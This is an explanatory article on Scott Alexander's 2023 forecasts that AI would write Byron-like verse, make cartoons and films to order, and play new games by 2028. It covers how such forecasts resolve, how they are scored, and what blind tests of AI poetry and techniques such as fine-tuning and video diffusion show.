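# Forecasts that AI would match humans at poetry, film-making and unfamiliar video games by 2028

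## The 2023 forecasts and how such questions are judged

In February 2023, the American blogger Scott Alexander published a list of predictions for the next five years, more than half of which was about artificial intelligence. Five of the predictions concern art or games. Alexander gave separate probabilities that by 1 January 2028 AI would be able to write verse he could not tell from Byron's, make a cartoon to order, make a feature film to order, play any computer game with unlimited practice, and play any computer game with no practice.

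The list comes at the end of a long post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), in which he first graded his predictions from 2018. He expected the new ones to embarrass him. He wrote that forecasting five years ahead feels fifty times harder than forecasting one year ahead, not five times harder. At the time, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, and people who followed AI were sharing screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

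| What AI would be able to do | Terms Alexander attached | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Write poetry he cannot tell from that of his favourite poets | He names Byron, Pope and Tennyson | 70% |
| Make a short cartoon clip to order | It "kind of resembles" the request | 40% |
| Play an arbitrary computer game, with unlimited self-play | An off-the-shelf system reaches the level of a mediocre human; programmers get a few days to connect it | 25% |
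| Play an arbitrary computer game, without unlimited self-play | It plays about as well as a first-time player and improves at about the same rate, or at worst an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) slower | 10% |
| Make a film to order | It equals existing big-budget films in quality | 2% |

Self-play is practice in which a system plays against copies of itself and trains on the results. A first-time player is a person who has never played the game before. "Without practice" is shorthand for the 10% forecast, in which the system may use what it learned from other games and may improve as it plays, but does not get a long period of private practice beforehand.

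Alexander imagined an AI system that would make a two-hour crossover film of Star Wars and Star Trek on request for two dollars. He did not think AI would get "quite that far" in five years.

### Deadline, criteria, judge

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a deadline, resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the answer yes or no), and someone to apply them. Alexander's forecasts have a firm deadline and a clear judge, but their resolution criteria are a problem. The judge is Alexander himself. He writes "I will count this as successful" of the self-play forecast, and the poetry forecast depends on what he is "unable to distinguish".

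Alexander did not say how to choose an "arbitrary" game. One drawn at random from an online shop is probably small, odd and slow, while one drawn at random from the hours people spend playing is probably fast and has opponents. He also did not say how many failures he would allow, or whether to measure the rate of improvement in hours or in games played, which matters a good deal for a machine that can play a thousand games at once.

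The same month, a rival forecaster estimated how likely this vagueness was to prevent a verdict. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) gives the self-play forecast a 35% chance of being true, 25% of being false and 40% of being "too hard to resolve". For the no-practice forecast, the figures are 30%, 25% and 45%. Excluding the unresolvable cases, the chances of yes are 58% and 55%, so this forecaster thought both feats slightly more likely than not and mainly doubted that anyone would be able to tell whether they had been achieved.

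Other questions avoid the problem by being narrower. *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset of VideoGameBench* (2025), on the forecasting website Metaculus, has the same deadline and will be settled by a benchmark score, with hardly any need for a judge. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) names a single game and allows the machine less than thirty minutes to learn it. Both are much easier to answer than Alexander's questions but further from what he wanted to know, because a system could do well on one game or a fixed set of games and still play a new one very badly.

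"Indistinguishable" is just as hard to define. On Manifold's *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing*, a question about an economist's blog, the creator suggested having Hanson hold back some drafts for comparison, or asking a hundred readers to stay off the blog for a month before the test. A trader pointed out that raters might still separate the two perfectly, giving every genuine essay 100 and every imitation 80, and the rule could count them as not distinguished.

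No criteria cover every case, so a judge eventually has to choose between the letter of a question and its spirit. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its writer's earlier prediction of when AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and calls it ambiguous as worded and "beaten in spirit". AI agents had settled more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the work on their own. Alexander met the same difficulty when he counted as true his 2018 forecast that an average person could hail a self-driving car in at least one US city. Readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the service in Phoenix covered only parts of the metropolitan area.

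Naming the judge early prevents some arguments about who decides, though not arguments about what the words mean. For a set of predictions about 2026, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* accepts the predictors' own grading and, if they give none, has an AI model decide based on the exact wording.

### How a market changes the question

Alexander also posted versions of these forecasts on Manifold, a prediction market site whose main markets use play money. Traders on a prediction market buy and sell yes and no shares, and people read the price of a yes share as the probability of a yes. If a yes share costs 0.30 and pays 1 when the answer is yes, anyone who thinks the chance is better than 30% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Some prediction markets use real money, and Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* that their monthly volume has grown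 from millions to billions of dollars, much of it in sports betting.

Alexander's Manifold wordings differ from his blog post, and each difference changes how hard the forecast is to meet. The film market, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full ...*, requires a result that is "more or less comparable" to a studio production and "pretty good". The system need not be on sale or open to the public, as long as somebody confirms that it exists. The market question also omits the post's two-dollar price. A laboratory that spent a million dollars of computing on one decent film and showed it to reporters might satisfy the market question, but would fall well short of what the post describes. Alexander's 2% and the market's price therefore refer to different events.

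Traders then found gaps in the new wording. One asked what happens if a coding agent writes the script, calls several video models and edits the result. Another proposed that it should count if one person could get one film for twenty seconds of prompting, or a thousand films for twenty thousand seconds. That seems a sensible reading of "to a prompt", but it is not a ruling. The required quality also affects the price. Manifold's companion question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie*, requires only the standard of famously bad films such as *The Room*. Its price has stood at 68%, compared with between 26% and 40% for the studio-quality version at various dates.

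For the no-practice forecast, the market is in some ways clearer than the post. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* requires the AI to cope with a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators, and to succeed more than half the time. But it changes the comparison to an "amateur human" who has not practised. One trader pointed out that this covers both a seven-year-old and an adult with thousands of hours in similar games. Others asked whether the game waits while the AI thinks, and what is allowed in the harness, the software around a model that feeds it the game, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A harness that lists enemy coordinates, for example, does much of what a player must do in a shooter.

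The version of the poetry question in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Alexander's markets, asks for verse indistinguishable from that of "a great Romantic poet". This excludes two of the three poets in the original question, since Pope died in 1744, before the Romantic period, and Tennyson was a Victorian. Byron still qualifies, and so now do Keats and Wordsworth. The new wording also drops the "I", so it is no longer clear who judges the verse. The deadline is less precise too, because several of the market titles read "In 2028", which could mean the first day of the year or any day in it.

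Alexander created these markets, so traders are betting partly on how he will interpret his own wording. A trader with a large "no" position in the film market wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he was "banking on Scott's honest interpretation" of "high quality" and "to a prompt". Under another post on the blog, a reader worried that Alexander might settle a different 2028 question, about AI as a political issue, on "vibes".

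### Scoring a probability

Once the judge has answered, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It ranges from 0, for a forecaster who gave that outcome 100%, to infinity, for one who gave it 0%.

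Alexander gave AI a 10% chance of matching humans at new games without practice by the deadline. If it does, his Brier score will be (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and his logarithmic score will be −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. If it does not, the scores will be (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. Lower is better on both measures. A forecast of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 either way. Alexander's score will be 0.24 better than that if AI fails and 0.56 worse if it succeeds, so his forecast has the better expected Brier score as long as the true chance is below 30%.

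Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the penalty for announcing something other than one's belief, and it is zero when p equals q.

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge when a near-certain forecast turns out wrong. If a studio-quality film arrives in time, Alexander's 2% forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.96, not much more than the 0.81 for a 10% forecast. The logarithmic penalties would be 3.91 and 2.30. Anyone who thinks the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible" matters will prefer the logarithmic score.

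One result cannot show that a probability was wrong, because 10% events do happen, and five results are not much better. If all five of Alexander's probabilities are exactly right, the expected number of events that occur is about one and a half and the expected average Brier score is roughly 0.15, but chance could move both figures considerably. Testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, takes many forecasts, preferably unrelated ones. These five are related because a general acceleration in AI would make all of them more likely.

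### Where the numbers come from

Alexander shows no calculation for the five forecasts, but elsewhere he uses or describes most of the ordinary methods.

One method is to start with a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, and adjust it for the current case. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Scott Alexander explained that to forecast a cease-fire in Ukraine, one might count how many wars that had lasted two years stopped in the third, then lower the figure because peace talks look unpromising. The method's weakness is that the forecaster must choose which events count as similar. In the same post, Alexander tried out an AI forecaster from FutureSearch, asking whether Prospera, a new special economic zone in Honduras, would have 10,000 residents by 2026. The system found that 55% of zones with significant foreign investment had reached that size after seven years,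 and gave a probability of 35%. Alexander would have said about 5%, since he guessed that about 400 people lived there. When the company asked its system how many residents there would be, it gave an estimate of 600.

Another method is to extend a trend. Alexander's 5% for an artificial pandemic worse than COVID before 2028 rests on an assumed risk of 1% per decade in 1985 that doubles every ten years. That gives 8 to 16% per decade for the 2020s, and about half that over five years. Trends fail when whatever drives them runs out. Alexander raised an example of this worry in the 2023 post, where he put the cost of training GPT-4 at 100 million dollars and noted that if the cost grew another hundredfold, even large companies would be risking the whole company.

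A forecaster can also split an event into conditions that must all hold and multiply their probabilities. FutureSearch does this for the film question, requiring that the system work from a text prompt, the film run at least ninety minutes, and the quality be broadly that of a studio. If each condition has a 50% chance and they are independent, the event has a 12.5% chance. But conditions are seldom independent, since one advance may satisfy several at once, and multiplying many of them can make almost anything look impossible. In 2018 Alexander gave a 1% chance that the US Supreme Court would substantially overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its abortion ruling, within five years. He reasoned that this would require two new Republican justices, a Senate that stayed Republican, and a court willing to break openly with precedent, all within that time. The court did overturn the ruling in that period,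 and he later thought 5 to 10% would have been right.

The last method is to compare one's forecast with that of someone who knows more. It fails when the better-informed person is wrong, or when only one of the two defers to the other. Bayesian Investor recorded a small example from 2018, when Alexander gave a 70% chance that some US state would approve single-payer health care by 2023. His rival was tempted to go well below that, but decided that Alexander probably knew more about the subject and said 60%. No state approved it by 2023.

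### Why 25% and 10% fit together

If one event guarantees another, it cannot be the more probable of the two. An AI passes Alexander's no-practice test if it plays a new game about as well as a first-time player and improves at no less than a tenth of the human rate. Such an AI would almost always pass the self-play test as well, because that forecast puts no limit on hours of practice. If a person needs thirty hours to become mediocre, the AI needs about three hundred. The exception is a system that starts at the level of a first-time player, learns quickly for an afternoon, and then stalls before it becomes mediocre.

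A program that passes with unlimited self-play may still fail without it, for example if it needs ten million rounds to become good at a game. Alexander seems to have had such programs in mind when he said he would not accept learning "millions of times slower".

If one treats no-practice success as a subset of self-play success, his numbers imply a 40% chance (10 divided by 25) that an AI able to master any game through self-play could also do so without practice. The remaining 15 points are the probability that AI succeeds only through enormous repetition. Bayesian Investor's 35% and 30% imply a chance of about 86%, and the prices that Accrue showed in June 2026, 65% and 43%, imply about 66%. All three pairs are coherent, but they imply different chances that general game-playing, if it comes, will come from AI that learns quickly rather than AI that needs enormous repetition.

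### What Alexander has written since

Alexander returned to the film forecast in February 2024, after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora and the Manifold price rose from about 30% to about 40%. He sketched "the dumbest possible way" to make a feature: have GPT-4 write a plot summary, expand it into a hundred-point outline, and turn each point into a minute of film for Sora to generate. He granted that this would not work yet, because he doubted that Sora could do sound and because it would not keep actors and style consistent from one clip to the next. But he thought the task needed "incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough". That sounds much more hopeful than 2%, though he gave no new probability. He also described the market question as asking for a "pretty good" film, which is the market's standard and not the one in his original post.

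His more recent forecasts are about AI in general. In 2023 he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a meaningless term, but in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, June 2026) he defined it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

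## Poetry that passes for Byron, Pope or Tennyson

Alexander's 70% forecast about poetry concerns only whether one reader can tell Byron, Pope or Tennyson from an imitation, not whether the imitation is good. Byron published a good deal of weak verse, so an AI could fulfil the forecast with a weak poem that Alexander mistook for one of Byron's.

Imitating these three poets is harder than imitating poetry in general, because all three wrote mostly in rhyme and metre and each had favourite forms. A reader who knows their work can reject an imitation from its form alone. Pope favoured the heroic couplet, a rhymed pair of ten-syllable lines. Byron wrote *Don Juan* in eight-line stanzas that rhyme ABABABCC (each letter stands for one rhyme sound), and the closing couplet often contains a joke. Tennyson's *In Memoriam* uses four-line stanzas that rhyme ABBA.

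The wording does not rule out picking the best of many outputs. If only one AI poem in twenty would fool Alexander, someone who generated fifty would have a 92% chance of getting at least one that would, though they would still need the taste to find it. The wording also sets no length, and a canto would be harder to pass off than a couplet because it gives the reader more to judge and the imitator hundreds of chances to make a mistake. It is also unclear whether AI must pass for all three poets or only one.

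These are Alexander's favourite poets, so he has presumably read a lot of their work, and a real poem that he recognises would test only his memory. Whoever sets the test would have to use obscure poems, and some of those are obscure because they are not very good, which would make them easier for the AI to match. Alexander would also have to avoid search engines. The poetry forecast is more lenient than the self-play forecast in that it does not require an off-the-shelf system, so a model specially trained on Byron would count.

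### How a language model writes verse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. The number for "love" does not indicate how the word sounds, or that it rhymes with "glove" and not with "move". The model can learn this only indirectly, from the poems, song lyrics and rhyming dictionaries in its training data. Metre is harder to learn, because tokens do not correspond to syllables and writers hardly ever mark which syllables they stress. A convincing imitation of Pope also needs a few rhymes that now look like mistakes, such as "join" with "line", which was a good rhyme in 1711.

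The model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the model cannot go back to change it. This may seem to leave no room for planning a rhyme. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) offered that explanation in *Creating a digital poet*, after spending seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry, in the manner of a poetry workshop, without getting it to keep up steady rhyme and metre.

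But a model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. The 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the researchers found activity representing "rabbit", the word that went on to end the line. When they suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". So GPT-4's trouble in Hebrew needs another explanation. Part of it may be that written Hebrew leaves out most vowels, which hides the sound of words even more than English spelling does.

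The later stages of training may make a model's poetry less interesting, even when it rhymes well. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it to be helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What genre of writing is AI generated poetry*, pointed out that companies do not usually select these people for their expertise. Hullman, a computer scientist with a master's degree in experimental poetry, thinks that the poetry experts admire tends to defy the reader's expectations. If most raters prefer clear, pleasant verse with obvious rhymes, training on their preferences will make the model more likely to write it. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion under her post could say how much of the effect comes from this training and how much from the old rhymed verse that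 models learn from earlier.

### The 2024 test that included Byron

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known blind test of AI poetry in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They took five poems, none of them very famous, by each of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for "a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept the first five poems it wrote for each, regardless of quality. Each participant read five real poems and five imitations for one named poet and had to say whether the poet or ChatGPT had written each one.

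According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, the 1,634 participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. The five poems they were least likely to judge as human-written were all by human poets.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities. Porter and Machery told some of them that a human had written the poems, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing about authorship. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data from the 230 people in the third group. On a seven-point scale of how good the poem was, these readers gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. When they guessed whether a human or an AI had written each poem, they were right 47.3% of the time. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while ChatGPT imitated the other five poets,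 so the experiment did not compare Byron's own poems with imitations of Byron.

Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. Readers expected to like human poetry better, enjoyed the AI poems more, and concluded that a human must have written them. When a real poem puzzled them, they assumed that a machine had failed to make sense. The reanalysis by Chen and colleagues fits this. Among readers of the same poem, after allowing for each reader's tendency to answer "human", every extra point on the quality scale raised the chance of a "human" verdict by 11.5 percentage points. This was equally true of real poems and imitations. They also found that, in the first experiment, readers who gave reasons such as beauty, soul or emotion had called the poem human 90% of the time, while those who complained that it was generic, soulless or clichéd had done so 7% of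 the time.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem can also affect how much they like it. Those who learned that "an AI program" had written the poems rated them 0.81 points lower than those who saw a poet's name. Either way, these readers' sense of what a human would write did not help them tell the human poems from the AI poems in this set, because most of the poems they liked were written by AI.

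### What the critics got right

Critics replied that these readers' preferences are weak evidence of the poems' quality. Of the participants, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, and 66.8% were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, agreed with Porter and Machery about why such readers liked the AI poems, but found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in any of the fifty. In UVA Today's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor said the result might simply be a matter of taste.

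Other evidence also suggests that untrained readers are poor judges of poetry. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025) inferred the quality of 90 poems from where each had appeared. The best non-expert ranking had a correlation of 0.38 with the order this gave, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reached 0.87. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, in which students read thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them. They praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and were unenthusiastic about a sonnet by Donne.

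This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ChatGPT 3.5 was a better poet than Dickinson, but it matters less for Alexander's forecast, which is only about whether he can tell AI poems from human ones. Davis's observations about metre and rhyme are more important for that. He excluded one "Chaucer" poem that copied the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the 49 remaining imitations, all but two were in a plain alternating metre, 42 were in four-line stanzas, and almost all used the two most common rhyme schemes, AABB and ABAB. He then tried a rule that ignores meaning and labels a poem AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of those rhyme schemes. The rule correctly classified about 88% of the human poems and about the same share of the AI poems.

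The five imitations of Byron were typical. All of them had four-beat lines in four-line stanzas, and one began with the first line of Byron's "She Walks in Beauty". A reader whose favourite poets include Byron would quickly recognise them as imitations.

Training in literature, however, did not reliably help people identify the AI poems. Hullman got every poem right with little effort on a short quiz based on the experiment, but a writer for the Center for the Digital Future who has a doctorate in English literature scored 60% and took a fake Byron poem for a real one (*Can you only GenAI your way to the middle?*). In the experiment, participants with more experience of poetry did no measurably better than the rest. Davis thought readers would score very high if they could see five examples of each kind first. Nobody had shown these readers what AI verse of the time looked like, but Alexander,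 who writes about AI for a living, will have seen plenty.

Average readers had been failing this kind of test for years. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites a 2017 experiment by Hopkins and Kiela in which people misjudged 48.6% of the human poems and 53.8% of the AI ones. The model was a small neural network of a kind no longer in use. If fooling casual readers were enough to fulfil the forecast, it would have come true in 2017, six years before Alexander made it.

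### Tests with better readers

Several groups have since tested readers who know more about poetry than Porter and Machery's did. After their workshop with GPT-4, Tohar and colleagues gave 50 humanities students and graduates six poems each, three by the model and three by established Hebrew poets. The readers judged 54% of the real poems and 52% of the AI poems to be human. On average they were right 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points. The researchers had chosen their 18 AI poems from 30, to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. These AI poems were better than Porter and Machery's, but the study used modern free verse. The model had failed at rhyme and metre, which imitating Byron, Pope or Tennyson would require.

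In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people who know English poetry to judge whether each of twenty poems was written by a human or an AI. They correctly identified 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The AI poems came from three freely available models, each given two sample poems by the writer it was to imitate. But the human poems were by eleven little-known writers who post their work online, and "love u" is among the most common two-word phrases in them. The study therefore doesn't show that readers would mistake AI poems for Tennyson's.

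The closest parallel to Alexander's case may be in classical Chinese poetry, which also has strict rules of form and famous poets of the past. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers each sorted the same 600 poems into human and AI work. None was a professional poet, but all had more than ten years of schooling in classical poetry. They did poorly, averaging 39% on a measure that weights human and AI poems equally and gives 100% for perfect sorting.

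Some models still break the rules of poetic form. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), experts rating AI poems in the style of the Tang dynasty gave Google's Gemma model 4.56 for keeping to the theme but only 1.72 for following the metrical rules, and English words occasionally appeared in Chinese lines. The study's language-model judges missed these faults, so someone generating a thousand imitations of Pope could not have relied on judges like these to remove the bad lines.

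The most recent of these tests, which used the newest model, shows how much the results depend on the instructions. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people studying Korean literature each ranked the poems in 40 sets of three by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote from an ordinary prompt, and one that it wrote with guidance about measurable features of form. A poem got two points for first place and one for second. On average, each reader gave the human poems 48.8 points, the guided AI poems 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2. One difference was that the unguided poems joined phrases with more grammatical connections than human poets use, and the guidance removed most of this excess.

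The gap between the human and the guided poems was small enough to be due to chance, but as the study notes, this does not prove the two were equally convincing.

### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning is a stronger way than prompting to get a model out of its usual voice. It means training the model further on chosen texts, in this case an author's complete works. The best evidence on this concerns prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, which train professional authors. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included twenty sample passages.

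The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut the author's complete works into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe what happened in each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the passage. They held back from training the passages that the human writers had imitated, so that the model could not have memorised them.

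The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The results below are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage and a value below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| Readers | Question | AI with a prompt only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
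|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA writers | Which is better written? | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 1.82 | 5.42 |

When the models were given only a prompt, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which is based on the same experiment and counts the majority verdict on each pair, reports that these experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs. After the models were fine-tuned, the same experts chose the AI passage about 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. The general readers had liked the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, and 54% of the more than 86,000 readers who took a similar quiz in the *New York Times* also preferred the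 AI passages.

Fine-tuning mainly removed habits that gave the AI away. An automatic detector caught 97% of the passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Cliché density accounted for about a sixth of the link between how detectable a passage was and how little the trained writers liked it before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. So the bland voice that Davis and Hullman noticed is a default that fine-tuning can remove with modest effort. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost at $81 per author, and the imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on.

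Byron, Pope and Tennyson all left thousands of lines of verse that anyone may use freely, so a model could be fine-tuned on their work in the same way. It is unclear how far the result would carry over. The readers chose between two imitations, one by a machine and one by a young writer paid $75. When they judged style, they had a passage by the real author for comparison, but they did not have to pick out the real author's work from among imitations. The closer of two imitations can still be easy to tell from the original. Imitations of these poets would also have to scan, which prose does not. A fine-tuned model that caught Pope's tone but put eleven syllables in every fifth line would not fool readers who know his verse well.

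### How many poems a fair test needs

Suppose that somebody does train a model on Byron, and Alexander agrees to a test. The cleanest design shows him pairs, each with one real and one AI poem, and asks him which is real. This removes any tendency to answer "human" or "AI" too often. A reader with no ability at all will be right half the time. If he judges n pairs and has a chance p of being right about each, the chance that he gets at least k right is:

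P(at least k correct) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. With 20 pairs there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more right answers. Someone guessing therefore gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be good evidence that Alexander can tell the difference.

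A score below 15 means much less. If he can pick the real poem 70% of the time, which most people would call being able to tell, he will reach 15 only 42% of the time. More often than not, the test would miss a real ability. Longer tests do better:

| Pairs | Score needed | Chance for someone guessing | Chance if right 60% of the time | Chance if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 42% |
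| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 24% | 78% |
| 100 | 61 | 1.8% | 46% | 98% |

Someone who first thought it equally likely that Alexander was guessing or that he was right 70% of the time should still give the second possibility a 37% chance if he failed a 20-pair test, and a 95% chance if he passed. A small test can therefore show that AI has not fooled him but can hardly show that it has, which is the only result that would make the forecast true. A hundred pairs would be enough to tell whether he was guessing or right 70% of the time, though he would have to read two hundred poems. Even a test of that size would, more often than not, fail to detect a reader who was right 60% of the time.

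The same arithmetic applies to the published studies. Tohar's readers saw six poems each. If fifty readers together do no better than chance, that is good evidence that the average reader cannot tell the difference, but a few of them might be able to, and six poems each are too few to identify them. This matters because the forecast is about one reader, who chose these poets because he loves them.

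### How Alexander judged pictures

Alexander has not published a poetry test, but in 2024 he ran one with pictures, asking his readers to say which of 50 were by humans and which by AI. About 11,000 people took part. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60% and an average of 66% among professional artists. Five people got 49 of the 50 right.

He did not object to choosing the best of many outputs. He got the AI pictures from people who were good at making them, and threw out any with mangled hands or garbled text. He also avoided the glossy style that readers already associated with AI, and left out human pictures with features that would have proved their origin too easily. If he treated poetry the same way, the AI side could enter its best work, and he would leave out poems like ChatGPT 3.5's quatrains.

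Alexander was also generous about what counts as success. His readers did better than chance, but he still wrote that AI artists "pass the test with room to spare". By his account, Alan Turing had proposed that a machine passes if 30% of people cannot tell it from a human, and the average AI picture had fooled about 40%. The reader in the last column of the table is right 70% of the time. If that reader errs equally on human and AI poems, the AI just passes by Turing's standard. But it fails by the wording of the forecast, "unable to distinguish", because the reader can still usually tell which poems are human.

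By his own account, he isn't especially good at spotting AI work either. A friend who makes digital art picked out AI pictures that he had thought were well hidden. He especially liked one of them, a ruined gateway, and she explained at length why its ornaments made no sense. Most of his readers also recognised it as AI. Chen and colleagues, who also reanalysed this test, report that only 22% of the people who chose the gateway as their favourite thought it was human work, compared with 9% of everyone else.

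They also found that people took their own favourite picture for human 77% of the time, while others took the same pictures for human 55% of the time. The effect was about the same whether a human or an AI had made the picture, and it was no weaker among people who knew human art well. The data came from Alexander's own readers. If he is like them, he is most likely to attribute to Byron the poems he enjoys, and a person choosing which AI poems to send him would naturally choose enjoyable ones. He knows these three poets much better than he knows painting, though, which may help him.

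### Which readers AI already fools

For people who seldom read poetry, AI had met the forecast by 2024 at the latest, with a weak model and nobody picking out its best poems. The Hebrew and Chinese tests suggest that AI has also met the forecast for educated non-specialists, at least in free verse and in one strict tradition outside English. Trained writers still rejected prose from prompted models in 2025, but they preferred AI prose once the model had been trained on the author's work.

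The forecast describes a test in which someone who knows the work of Byron, Pope or Tennyson reads the output of a model trained on that poet, and none of these tests did that. Most of the evidence also comes from models that are now old. GPT-5.2 is the newest model tested, and the experts on prose judged GPT-4o. Improvements since then can only have made imitation easier.

With about a year to go, 70% looks a little low if Alexander tests poetry the way he tested pictures, using short poems picked by skilled people. A fine-tuned model would then probably fool him often enough to meet the standard he took from Turing. But 70% looks too high if he insists on long extracts, allows no selection and means "unable" literally, because a single false rhyme or anachronism in a hundred lines of *Don Juan* could then reveal that a machine wrote them.

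## A short cartoon clip made to order

Alexander gave a 40% chance that AI would be able to make a "short cartoon clip that kind of resembles what you want", the easier of his two film forecasts. He did not say how short the clip could be, whether it needed sound, or how many attempts the user could have. A few lines earlier he had written "short cartoony YouTube clip", which suggests something people might choose to watch.

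A system that was never released to the public would satisfy the cartoon forecast, because Alexander gave that forecast only one probability. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, he gave two for pornographic deepfakes, 70% that the technology would be possible and 30% that an average person would be able to get it.

Systems that could just about do this already existed. In autumn 2022 Meta had shown Make-A-Video and Google had shown Imagen Video, which turned a sentence into about five seconds of silent, wobbly video. Another Google system, Phenaki, could follow a series of prompts for two minutes, at a very low resolution. None of them was available to the public. By a generous standard, AI might already have met the forecast when Alexander made it. He evidently thought otherwise, so he must have wanted a clip that looked better or followed the request more closely.

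### How a model turns noise into video

One second of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames per second contains about 66 million numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. Working on all of them would be far too slow, so engineers first train one network, the encoder, to compress video into far fewer numbers, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the picture from them. In a common design, the encoder shrinks the height and width eightfold and the number of frames fourfold, and stores 16 numbers at each position. That leaves about 1.4 million numbers, 48 times fewer. The decoder cannot restore every fine detail, which is one reason small lettering and distant faces go wrong.

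The next stage, diffusion, makes a compressed video out of random noise. In one widespread version, engineers take the compressed form of a real video, x, and mix it with noise, n:

z = (1 − t)x + tn

Here t runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). A network receives z, t and a caption, and learns to predict n − x, the direction from the video towards the noise. To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise and takes a few dozen small steps against the direction the network predicts. The early steps set the layout and broad movement, and the later ones fill in detail. Then the decoder turns the result into frames.

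The text affects every step. The network makes one prediction with the prompt, p, and one without it, u, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = u + w(p − u)

With w = 1, the prompt has its ordinary effect. Raising w makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but raising it too far produces garish colours and stiff movement. Guidance cannot help with words the model learned poorly from captions. "Left" is probably one of them, because in a caption it may mean the viewer's left or the character's.

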